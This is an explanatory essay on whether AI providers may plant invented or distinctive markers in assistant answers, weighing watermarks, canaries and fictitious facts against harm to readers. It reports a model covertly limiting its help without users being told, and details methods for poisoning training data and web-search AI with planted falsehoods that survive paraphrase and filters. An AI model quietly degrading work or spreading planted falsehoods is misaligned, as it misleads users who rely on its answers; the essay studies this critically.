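# The ethics of planting false or distinctive markers in AI answers

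## What a marker in an AI answer is and why someone would plant one

A marker in an AI answer is any feature that lets someone later recognise the answer or text derived from it. Planting markers is a much older practice than AI. Mapmakers used to draw fictitious towns on their maps to catch copyists, as Imperial College London notes in *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained on copyrighted material*. A company that runs an AI assistant (a provider) could similarly plant markers in the assistant's answers. Whether it may do so is an ethical question because people rely on those answers.

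Suppose a user asks an assistant for the history of a lighthouse, and the provider wants to be able to recognize the answer if it turns up elsewhere. The provider could plant one of three kinds of marker, only the first of which gives the reader something false to believe. A false marker could be a keeper who never lived, such as an Amos Tredwick who tended the lamp in the 1870s. A true distinctive marker could be an accurate anecdote that almost no other account mentions, such as the real keeper stabling a cow in the oil store one hard winter. A statistical watermark leaves the facts alone and uses a secret key to choose between near-synonyms ("built" or "erected", "storm" or "gale"), creating a pattern that no reader would notice but that a detector with the key can find.

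### Reasons to trace an answer

The main commercial reason to plant a marker is to detect distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. A rival sends a large number of questions to a provider's model, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider cannot practically block this harvesting. The provider can, however, leave a trace in its answers that survives into the rival's model, then question that model to look for the trace. If the rival's assistant also names Amos Tredwick as the person tending the lamp, the provider has evidence it could present in court.

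Another reason to plant a marker is to detect leaks. An assistant that works from confidential files may reveal their contents in its answers, and the owner of the files would want to know before an outsider does. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes a test that uses a "canary", a string made only to be recognised. Testers insert it into one of the private examples that a model receives with its instructions, then check whether it appears in the model's answers. A canary can be a plain falsehood, such as the statement that the sun rises from the west. A marked answer could also help an employer find out which copy of a confidential reply reached a newspaper.

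Researchers may have a different reason to plant a marker, such as measuring how much of what people write about lighthouses next year comes from chatbots. Ordinary facts are little use for this because they have too many possible sources, while an invented fact has only one. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent twenty minutes writing a web page about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs, including a championship that does not exist. In less than a day, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The journalist could be confident that it came from that page because nobody else had ever made it. The same reasoning applies when an invented fact passes from a chatbot's answers into what people write.

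The markers that providers use today have a more modest purpose. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) both give compliance with that law as the reason for watermarking. Such a watermark can indicate that a particular company's model probably wrote or helped write a passage. It was not designed to track an idea through successive retellings, and does so poorly.

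### What survives a retelling

The evidence in a statistical watermark is spread thinly over many word choices, and rewording destroys those choices. Anthropic explains that Claude's watermark uses the key and the few preceding words to settle each choice, so changing one word spoils the checks on that word and the next few. If each check depended on a word and the four before it, for example, replacing one word in ten at random would leave about 59% of the checks intact (0.9 to the fifth power), and replacing one in four would leave about 24%.

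In tests, replacing words with synonyms sharply reduced detection of textGrain, the watermark that OpenAI released in October 2026. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports results for passages of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words. The detector's success rate was 92% on the original text, 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after they replaced a quarter. Short passages are harder to detect even without editing. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports detection in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology, compared with 95% of 400-token passages.

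The lighthouse answer is also hard to watermark because it consists largely of facts. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once the model has written the first word, only one continuation is correct, so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. The same is true of the year the lamp was first lit.

An invented fact is more likely than a watermark to survive paraphrase. Someone who retells the history of the lighthouse in a tourist leaflet, or translates it into Portuguese, means to change the words and keep the facts, and as far as they can tell, Amos Tredwick is one of those facts. Yang and colleagues point out that a distiller who paraphrases the harvested answers before training on them can remove word-level signals without losing any of the knowledge. This can remove a watermark, but the invented keeper will probably remain because the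 distiller takes him to be part of that knowledge.

The best experimental support for this comes from work on training data. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) made up a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a language model write varied documents about the pie, mixed them into the training text of small models, and measured whether the trained models predicted the invented facts better than a thousand control versions with other attributes (a Heritage Pie from France, for example). With 256 or more documents, less than 0.1% of the training text, the difference was statistically significant at every document length they tried. Varying the documents' style weakened the effect somewhat, but adding more documents largely made up for it. Filters that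 delete repeated passages did not catch the documents, because their longest shared phrase was "The Heritage Pie is a". After further training, a plain question about the pie was enough to run the test.

Still, 256 documents is a lot, and a single lighthouse answer among a million collected would probably leave no detectable trace in the rival's model. To catch a distiller, the provider would have to include Amos Tredwick in many answers, which many readers would then see. The marker can also be lost when people retell the answer. A short summary will omit the keeper's name, and a local historian who checks the records will remove it.

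A habit, like a fact, can outlast a change of wording. Yang and colleagues instructed a model to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained a smaller model on those answers. The smaller model ended 450 of 452 test answers with a question mark, compared with 23 of 452 for one trained on ordinary answers. In a larger test, which started from a different marked model, the habit passed less completely to small models from three developers. Twenty people who tried the marked versions in a laboratory rated them about the same as the unmarked one. This looks like a way to mark answers against distillation without telling anyone anything false. However, the paraphrasing in these experiments changed the users' questions and left the answers alone, so it is unclear how well the marker would hold up if a distiller deleted the closing question from every answer.

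### One marker for everyone, or one for each user

A shared marker appears in the answer given to every user who asks the same question. If everyone who asks about the lighthouse reads about Amos Tredwick, a leaflet that mentions him points to the assistant but not to any particular user. A per-user marker differs between users, so the provider can trace a copy to one of them. If one user gets Amos Tredwick and the next gets Josiah Pell, the name in the leaflet shows whose answer it came from.

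A few details are enough to tell users apart. Six invented details with ten possible values each give a million combinations. True details also work. If an answer may include or leave out each of twenty accurate anecdotes, there are 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, again about a million. But per-user markers are easier to discover than shared ones, because two users who compare their answers will see different names for the keeper and know that something is wrong.

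The watermarks now in use at Anthropic and OpenAI are shared markers. Anthropic states that nobody can trace its watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat, and Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector shows only whether it finds a watermark, without identifying the user. The companies chose this design; no technical limit required it. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a watermark that already holds several sets of keys and draws one at random for each request to keep repeated answers varied. A provider that assigned the sets by account instead would be closer to a per-user marker.

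### Planted falsehoods, ordinary errors and the public record

AI answers contain plenty of false statements that nobody planted, and to a reader they look the same as planted ones. A researcher writing in The Laconia Daily Sun asked ChatGPT about the scene in the film *Good Will Hunting* that refers to Hitler. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in vivid detail. With a false marker, someone at the provider chooses an untrue statement, puts it into the answer and keeps a note of it so as to recognise it later. In the hot-dog story, an outsider planted the falsehood and the providers passed it on unknowingly.

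As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a provider planting false facts in the answers its users read. Most documented cases involve markers in training data or prompts.

The people who plant markers in training data are usually researchers or owners of copyrighted text who want to catch anyone training on that text without permission. The Imperial College team presented "copyright traps" in 2024, and Heritage Pie is another example. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares several designs, including a rare but real word such as "vellichor" and a made-up technical claim about a "Weinberg transform". The detection rates were 57.7% for the rare word and 59.8% for the made-up claim, so in that setting using a falsehood improved detection only slightly.

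The closest case to a provider planting falsehoods in answers involves prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant (also recounted in *Inside Claude Code*). The blogger alex000kim (2026) found a setting in the code that has Anthropic's server add decoy tool definitions to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's own words. Anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would then record tools that do not exist. These falsehoods are deliberate, but they appear in the model's instructions rather than its answers, and they are meant more to spoil copied data than to identify it. A remote switch controlled the setting, so the code does not show how often it was on.

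Two other practices discovered in 2026 are less like planting a false fact in an answer. According to a Reddit post reported by The Decoder, Claude Code altered the date format and an apostrophe in its prompt to signal whether certain users appeared to be in China. This was a marker, but it put no false fact in any answer. The other practice was giving weaker help. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic had limited how well its model Claude Fable 5 would help with building rival models, in a way users could not see. The company later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible.

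The lack of a documented case is only somewhat reassuring, because one could have happened without becoming known. The Claude Code findings came to light because part of the software runs on users' machines, where people can inspect it. A provider that inserted Amos Tredwick on its own servers would leave no such code for users to find. A user who noticed the error would most likely assume the model had made something up again.

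The ethical analysis therefore has to rely largely on a hypothetical case, with some help from similar practices. How much would the provider learn from an invented keeper that it could not learn from the cow in the oil store, or from a watermark? Who would believe in Amos Tredwick, and how might that belief harm them? It also matters whether inventing him is wrongful deception even if nobody is harmed, and whether people who found out would still trust the assistant's other answers. Per-user markers raise a problem of fairness if some people get the accurate history and others do not. Disclosing the practice in a general notice that some answers contain markers would not settle all of this, because a reader of the lighthouse's history still could not tell which keeper was real.

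## What an invented fact can prove that a true one cannot

A false marker harms readers, even if it only misleads them about one lighthouse keeper, so the provider can justify it only if it yields knowledge that the provider could not get honestly. If a true anecdote or a search through old answers would settle the matter equally well, inventing Amos Tredwick is not justified.

### Why one invented name is strong evidence

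Statisticians express the strength of a piece of evidence as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if copying took place, divided by the probability of seeing it if copying did not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | copying) / P(evidence | no copying)

Suppose a tourist leaflet names Amos Tredwick as the keeper. Perhaps half of the people who copied the assistant's history would leave the name in, so the top number is 0.5. The bottom number is the probability that a writer with no link to the answer would give the keeper that name, perhaps one in a million. The ratio is then 500,000.

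The story of the cow in the oil store is much weaker evidence of copying. It is true, so a leaflet writer could have found it in an old logbook without using the assistant. If one independent account in 200 includes the cow, and copiers keep it half the time, as they do the name, the ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.005, or 100.

The provider's conclusion should also depend on how common copying is. The odds of copying after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one leaflet in 1,000 draws on the assistant, the odds start at 1 to 999. The cow raises them to about 1 to 10, so the writer probably did not copy. The name raises them to about 500 to 1, though people may well remember the cow better. These inputs are illustrative, but the gap between the two results comes entirely from the bottom number of the ratio, which is the chance that the detail would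 appear without copying.

A false statement is poor evidence of copying if someone could easily make the same mistake independently. If the assistant says the lamp was first lit in 1874 when the true year is 1847, a careless writer could swap the same two digits. In *SentinelRAG*, Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in databases that AI systems search before answering. Their design adds documents about things that do not exist, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, while an older design adds false connections between real things, such as a claim that aspirin treats type 2 diabetes. They asked several systems that contained no markers 200 questions each and counted how often the planted answer came up anyway. The rate never exceeded 1% for the invented things, but it reached 29% for the false connections on a collection of financial documents.

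That difference determines how many questions a test needs. Kwok and colleagues assumed a 30% chance of a coincidental match for each false connection, so two matches in a row would happen by luck 9% of the time, far above their 1% limit. Two questions could therefore never expose a copied database. For invented things they assumed a 2% chance, and two questions exposed a copied database in roughly 80% to 86% of trials.

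Even a well-chosen name shows only that a text derives from the assistant's answer, perhaps indirectly. Once the leaflet is in print, a second writer can copy the name Amos Tredwick from it without ever having used the assistant. The provider should also draw the name at random, because if it asks a language model to make one up, another model asked for a Victorian lighthouse keeper might produce the same name.

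### How far true examples can go

One true detail is weak evidence, but the provider could use several. Suppose the history has six places that call for an example, such as a shipwreck or a hard winter, and eight true examples would suit each place equally well. An unrelated text that draws on the same examples would match all six choices by chance once in 262,144 (8<sup>6</sup>) cases. A match on all six is therefore good evidence, but it is possible only if all six examples survive the retelling.

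| Examples that survive | Probability of a chance match | Expected matches in 100,000 unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 262,144 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 32,768 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 in 512 | 195 |
| 2 | 1 in 64 | about 1,560 |
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 12,500 |

The table's figures are for a suspect text that leaves out the missing examples. If the text has an example in all six places and only some of them match, the evidence is even weaker. About one unrelated text in six would agree with the answer in at least two places, because there are many ways to pick two places out of six.

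Writers also favour some true examples over others, and most prefer the famous shipwreck to the obscure one. If an answer uses the most popular example in two places, and 40% of independent writers would choose each, then 16,000 of 100,000 unrelated texts would match both. With obscure examples that only 2% of writers would choose, the number falls to 40. Both figures assume that the two choices are independent, but a writer may take both stories from the same local history book, which would make chance matches more common. An obscure true example can be almost as strong evidence as an invented one, but the provider may have to pass over a better example to use it.

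Invented details have a larger advantage when the provider wants to identify a user. Telling 100 million users apart takes about 27 bits, or 27 yes-or-no distinctions. A choice among eight examples gives 3 bits, so nine such choices have to survive. If only two do, about 1.6 million users still match. An invented forename and surname, each drawn from a list of 1,000, give a million combinations, or about 20 bits. One surviving full name narrows 100 million users to about 100, and a second is normally enough to identify one user.

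Nine true choices are enough only if the provider already knows that the text came from one of its users. If it compares an unrelated text with all 100 million combinations, it should expect 0.75 matches by chance, so it could easily flag someone who had nothing to do with the text. With three more surviving choices, it should expect about one chance match for every 690 unrelated texts.

False details lose most of their advantage when the group of suspects is small. An employer who sent a confidential reply to 40 people needs only 6 bits to tell them apart, and two surviving true choices provide that. The employer can vary which accurate examples each person receives, without lying to anyone.

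### What the experiments tested

The Heritage Pie experiment shows how to measure the bottom half of the likelihood ratio in a trained model. Cui and colleagues compared the planted facts with the control versions by the model's loss, a measure of how unexpected it finds a text, and expressed the difference as a z-score:

z = (loss on the planted facts − average loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

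A score below −1.7 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. For a real dish, even a very low score might only mean that the model was trained on a cookbook.

The team also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, which had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. After further training on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 documents about the pie, the z-score was −5.4. It was still −4.6 after another round of training on trivia questions. When they asked this model about the pie, it gave the planted details 76.5% of the time, far more often than it would have by guessing. This matters to a provider investigating a rival, because the provider can usually question the rival's model but cannot inspect its loss.

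Cui and colleagues also built a filter that looks for phrases with an unusual combination of frequency and loss. It easily picked out two older kinds of marker, random strings and repeated passages, while the pie documents blended in with ordinary text. But the marker weakened as the team enlarged the training set from 100 million to a billion tokens while planting the same number of documents.

None of this harmed human readers. The team plans for website owners to hide the pie documents in their pages, where scrapers collect them and visitors never see them. Kwok and colleagues rely on ordinary users having no reason to ask about Xylophine-9, although in a small database of 1,000 documents their markers still changed the search results for about 10% of ordinary questions. An assistant can't hide an invented fact this way in a history of a lighthouse, because a tourist who asks for the history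 reads the same text as a distiller.

An earlier attempt to use knowledge as a watermark avoided falsehoods. In *Turning Your Strength into Watermark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to recognise stolen copies of a model. They turned the word "watermark" into numerical character codes and put the numbers into lists inside short Python programs, such as one that sorts a list. After training the model on these programs, they recovered the numbers almost every time by asking it related programming questions. They required the knowledge carrying the mark to be logical and factual because factual errors could make the model less reliable.

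A list of numbers in a sorting example is neither true nor false, and any other list would teach the reader the same thing. A list of nine letters chosen at random carries about 42 bits, more than enough to tell 100 million users apart. In programming answers, then, a provider can include as much identifying information as an invented name would carry without stating a falsehood, as long as the copier keeps the list. This is harder to do in a history of a lighthouse, which has few details that can be chosen arbitrarily.

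The closest test of per-user false markers used decoy websites. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 sites about people and companies that did not exist. Each site showed every visiting scraper (a program that collects web pages) its own set of ten invented details, such as a home town or a favourite food. After two months the team asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. Eighteen repeated details that the team could trace to particular scrapers, and the other four returned nothing about the sites.

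Each detail came from a pool of at least 1,000 values, so the team put the probability of a chance match at about 1 in 1,000 for one detail and 1 in a million for two. They still ignored any scraper linked to a chatbot by only one detail from one site. They also discarded numerical matches, because some chatbots rounded numbers, and a chatbot that mentioned its 2024 knowledge cutoff could appear to have read a site that used 2024 as a marker. In a few cases, two visitors had received the same value, such as the name John. A provider planting false details would face the same problems and would be safer using a name than a year.

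The study also found that a per-user marker identifies the first recipient, who may not be the person or company that used the text. Details shown only to Google's scraper appeared in answers from Grok, Perplexity and Qwen, apparently because those chatbots drew on Google's search results. Similarly, if the name Josiah Pell appears in a newspaper, the provider can tell whose answer contained it, but not whether the answer was sent to the newspaper by that user or by a colleague who found it on the printer.

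### Searching stored answers

A provider can also look for copies without changing its answers. It stores everything its model writes and searches for the stored answer closest in meaning to a suspicious text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested this by building a model that rewrites whole paragraphs. Its heaviest rewriting cut detection of one statistical watermark from 100% to about 57%. When the team searched a database of 15 million stored outputs, they found 97.3% of the rewritten passages based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

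That error rate means about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 unrelated texts, comparable to the 1,560 for two surviving true examples. The method is accurate enough to find candidates for closer study, but not to accuse anyone. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists it among effective defences against paraphrasing, and *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025) describes plagiarism researchers using similar searches to find both reworded and translated copies.

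Repeated paraphrasing can defeat a search of stored answers. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, cites a result in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the method's accuracy by 75%. According to the survey, only the model's owner can run the search, and storing every answer raises privacy concerns.

Stored answers also make planted errors less necessary, because some of the assistant's accidental errors may be as distinctive as Amos Tredwick. If the assistant gave the lighthouse a fictitious architect by mistake, and the leaflet names the same architect, the provider can find the match in its records. But the provider cannot count on any particular answer containing such an error, and it would have to check that other models do not make the same mistake.

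However, the search works only if the suspect text is a version of one stored answer. A distilled model writes new answers, which may resemble none of the answers it learned from. A person who takes two facts from a long history and adds ten of their own has not paraphrased it either. On a subject like the lighthouse, where every accurate account covers the same few events, a close match in meaning may only show that both writers got the facts right.

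### Watching accounts

Distillers have to collect a very large number of answers, which makes them detectable sooner than any marker would. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that produced more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced them through IP addresses, request details, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A planted fact could not have exposed the campaign that early, because a provider can't ask a rival's model about Amos Tredwick until the model is released.

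Providers have since made this harvesting much harder. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence. Newer accounts cannot edit a conversation's history to make Claude reveal its earlier reasoning. Classifiers with a false alarm rate below 0.1% block attempts to extract that reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and charges. Anthropic also said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers.

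The reduction applies to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic on "reasoning tokens". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI's result also concerns reasoning. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning in the company's internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither result measures how many finished answers a rival can still collect, and those are less valuable to a distiller but not worthless. 许 writes that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one trained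 only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

Outsiders may also be unable to check account records. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Planted facts avoid this problem because anyone can ask a rival's model who kept the lighthouse. If the provider had deposited a sealed list of its invented names with a third party beforehand, a court could compare the answers with the list.

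Even so, a match would not prove that the rival had harvested answers in breach of the provider's terms. The rival might have trained on a public web page written with the assistant's help. Outsiders can also check for markers that are not falsehoods. For example, anyone who questions the rival's model can see whether it ends its answers with a follow-up question, a habit that Yang and colleagues passed from one model to another. In the comparison of training-data markers described earlier, a false claim did only about two percentage points better than a rare real word. The case for using false facts against distillers is therefore weak, at least until someone shows that such facts survive a determined clean-up that removes the other markers.

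### Tracing what people retell

Answers that people retell are harder to trace without a planted falsehood. Suppose a guide repeats parts of the assistant's history on a tour, and a visitor then writes a blog post. The provider has account records for the guide but not the visitor, and a search of stored answers may find only two details that match the post. If both details are true examples, each chosen from a set of eight, an unrelated post would match both once in 64 cases. But if one is the invented Amos Tredwick, the provider can be fairly sure where the story started.

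It is uncertain how often this would work with people, since the experiments above tested machines. Results from a model trained on hundreds of documents about Heritage Pie are a poor guide to whether a tourist will remember a keeper's name. People may be more likely to retell the true story about the cow. If so, the invented name would turn up less often, though it would be stronger evidence when it did.

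A researcher who only wants to know how much people retell the assistant's answers can use true details, because the estimate does not require tracing any single text. Suppose one independent account in 200 mentions the cow, as before. Among 10,000 new accounts, about 50 should mention it by chance. If 150 do, the assistant probably accounts for about 100 of them, although nobody can say which. To rule out other causes, such as a television programme about the lighthouse, the researcher could take many lighthouses, have the assistant include an obscure true anecdote about each one in a randomly chosen group, and compare later accounts of that group with accounts of the rest.

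An invented fact is hardest to replace when the provider needs to trace one particular text after a person has retold it and only one or two details survive. Such tracing could matter in a leak investigation with millions of possible sources. The need is much less clear for an answer about the history of a lighthouse.

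## How planted falsehoods mislead people and spread

When a provider adds an invented person, Amos Tredwick, to the history of a lighthouse, only the provider knows the name is false. It also knows which of its answers contain the name, but it can't control where the name goes next. A reader may repeat it in a tourist leaflet, and the tourist office may post the leaflet online. An AI assistant that searches the web can then repeat the name to someone whose own answer the provider never marked, and a company can collect the page to train its next model.

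Old reference works show what people do with planted entries over decades, and recent experiments show how quickly AI systems repeat them.

### Fictitious entries that escaped

In 1919, players on the Chicago White Sox baseball team allegedly took gamblers' money to lose the World Series. In the best-known book about this "Black Sox" scandal, Eliot Asinof's *Eight Men Out* (1963), a thug called "Harry F." threatens the pitcher Lefty Williams and his family before the eighth game. Techdirt's *How A Key Story About The 1919 Black Sox Scandal* (2019) recounts that Asinof admitted in 2003 to having invented Harry F. to guard against copyright infringement. By then other writers had repeated the story. It affected how readers judged Williams, because losing out of fear for his family would make him less to blame than losing for money.

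Asinof gained little from inventing Harry F. Techdirt points out that if a later writer copied the character, this could show that the writer had used the book, but US copyright protects an author's wording, not the events described. The discovery also damaged the book's credibility. Asinof said he had invented a second character but never revealed which one. He died in 2008, so historians can now find that character only by checking the people in the book against other records.

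An editor of the 2001 New Oxford American Dictionary invented the word "esquivalience" to catch anyone copying the electronic edition. The entry defined it as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities and suggested that it came from a French verb meaning to dodge. The word later appeared on Dictionary.com, which credited it to a different dictionary, Webster's New Millennium. Anyone who checked the word in a second reference work could then have found support for it, although both entries came from the same invention.

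Mapmakers have long planted invented streets, known as trap streets, and occasionally whole towns. In the 1930s the General Drafting Company put an invented town called Agloe on its map, at a junction of dirt roads in the Catskill Mountains of New York. The name came from the scrambled initials of the company's director and his assistant. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, General Drafting suspected copying. Rand McNally replied that the place was real. Someone had seen the name on a map and opened the Agloe General Store at the junction. The shop eventually closed, but Google Maps showed Agloe until 2014.

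The shop hurt nobody, but it weakened the marker as evidence. A surveyor could now record the name Agloe without having seen General Drafting's map, which raised the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The same would happen if a village named a footpath after Amos Tredwick. A later copy of a false marker becomes weaker evidence of copying as more people believe the marker and act on it.

### Why "nobody would look it up" is a poor defence

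The usual defence of fictitious entries is that nobody looks up something that does not exist. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article made this argument about maps, saying that drivers would not enter an invented town as a destination and that trap streets are generally dead ends that no navigation system would use.

A planted entry works fairly well in a dictionary because readers are unlikely to come across it. Someone who wants the meaning of "evade" goes straight to that word and never sees the invented entry, "esquivalience". Even a reader who looked up 1,000 entries at random in a dictionary of 250,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of landing on it.

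The defence is weaker for a map, because people look at a whole area and see things they did not search for. Another commenter replied that some maps show a street beside his workplace where there is only farmland, and that the street would be very convenient if it existed. A driver could lose time looking for that street, whether a mapmaker planted it or drew it by mistake. The defence fails altogether for a book like Asinof's, because people read a narrative from beginning to end.

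An AI assistant's answer is worse still in this respect, because everyone who reads a marked answer sees the falsehood. When a user asks who kept the lighthouse, the provider writes the invented name into the reply, and the user reads it as the answer to a question they presumably asked because they wanted to know.

A provider can't use a planted falsehood to trace where an answer has travelled unless someone repeats it, and few readers will repeat one placed where they are unlikely to notice it. Hiding the falsehood where only machines will read it, as with Heritage Pie, doesn't help a provider trace what people retell.

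### From belief into print

Readers often believe invented details, even in subjects they know well. *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* (山下, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Lille University Hospital in France showed doctors plausible names of nonexistent diseases, presented as a language model's suggestions. Among the trainee doctors, 44% trusted the invented disease. A tourist knows far less about lighthouse keepers than a trainee doctor knows about diseases, and has less reason to be suspicious. Because the figure comes from one medical setting, it shows only that a high rate of belief is realistic.

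Writers then publish false details, and reviewers often miss them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 references added in 2025 alone pointed to works that AI had made up. Preprint moderators and journal reviewers caught only a fraction of them. Nobody had planted these errors, but a planted name would get from an AI answer into a publication in the same way. A false reference is easier to catch than a false lighthouse keeper, because anyone can search for the title. An editor who doubted that Amos Tredwick existed might have to find a lighthouse's staff records from the 1870s.

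### From the web back into AI answers

AI assistants can repeat a false detail within days of its appearing on the web. An experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows both how easily this happens and how often it fails. Southern described the experiment in October 2026 in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

The team first put 120 questions to ten AI search services, six of them Chinese products such as Doubao and Kimi, and recorded which websites the services cited. Many of the most cited sites allowed ordinary people to open an account and post. The team then published 27 articles on nine such sites, covering three topics:

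- an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced a problem in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%
- a real debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, supported by an invented statistic
- an invented product, a split keyboard that supposedly reduced pressure on the wrists.

Before publishing, the team checked that the invented names and numbers did not appear in the services' answers or in web search results. It then asked all ten services about the topics every day for a week. The percentages below count only responses from the day a service first cited one of the articles on that topic.

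| Topic | Services that cited an article | Responses citing an article | Responses repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Across the week and all three topics, only 7.5% of responses repeated a planted detail, but the rate varied widely between services. After first citing the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles, Doubao repeated planted details in about two thirds of its responses and Grok in about half. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its responses but repeated none of the details.

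Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion of a topic dilutes new claims, which would explain why the debate about programmers spread so poorly. This does not fully explain the keyboard's result, since nobody had written about that product before, although the web has plenty about real keyboards. The team says it cannot isolate a single cause. It also tried ten more invented topics, including a television show, a bookshop and a soymilk stall. Nine reached at least one service, and planted details appeared in 604 of 2,100 responses. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name.

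Where someone publishes the falsehood also matters. Over one week, none of the services cited any of the 40 articles the team placed on a self-hosted WordPress blog. So if a tourist repeats the claim about Amos Tredwick on a personal blog, it may go no further, while a post on a large public platform could reach other assistants quickly. The number of competing accounts probably matters too. A famous lighthouse has many histories that leave Tredwick out, but the leaflet may be the only online history of an obscure one.

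To limit harm, Liu and colleagues avoided claims about medicine, finance, politics and emergencies, and attributed their claims to institutions that do not exist. They deleted the posts they controlled within four weeks of the end of each phase, and added a research label to those they could still edit. They also reported their findings to all ten services.

These precautions had gaps. In a separate test, the team paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique. The firm published 13 posts in less than half an hour, and Doubao repeated details from them within an hour. The team did not control the firm's accounts, so it could only ask for the posts to be removed. Another test used conflicting articles about five real travel destinations. Although the team says it avoided safety and medical claims, one article warned that petroleum pollution in the sea exceeded a health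 threshold, which could have affected someone's holiday plans.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes a similar experiment with made-up terms such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones". The researchers rejected two ideas before testing. One was an invented medical regimen that might have hurt someone who came across it outside the study. The other was an invented aircraft that outperformed its real competitors, which could have turned up in searches about real aircraft performance. The same objection applies to Amos Tredwick, because the lighthouse is real and people ask about it.

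#### Warnings that readers never saw

*Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a much larger test with weaker safeguards, in which a marketing researcher used a language model to generate 50,000 pages of invented statistics in a single day. The pages covered subjects such as e-commerce and social media in 200 countries. Seven months later, Google had dropped them from its index, but ChatGPT had opened pages on the site about 72,000 times in the previous 30 days while answering questions. More than 330 other websites, including those of Shopify and DHL, linked to the site, and its figures had appeared in an academic paper and a bank's investment research.

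An assistant can open a page without using it, so the 72,000 visits do not show how many people received a false figure. But the experiment clearly reached people who knew nothing about it. Yesilyurt admits in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), his reflections on the episode, that none of the people whose questions ChatGPT was answering had agreed to take part.

The site showed its warning only to human visitors, and only on the home page. Yesilyurt, posting as metehanai, explained in *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* that he had hidden the notice from AI crawlers in case they used it to discount the content. Someone who asked ChatGPT about online shopping in Brazil could therefore receive a false figure from an inner page with no warning. He had left the site running as of October 2026.

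Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and published fake studies about it. They made the falsehood easy to spot. The papers thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy and stated that the work was made up, and the name was a clue because "mania" is a psychiatric term. Several popular chatbots still presented the condition as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. At least one group of medical researchers also cited the fake work in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

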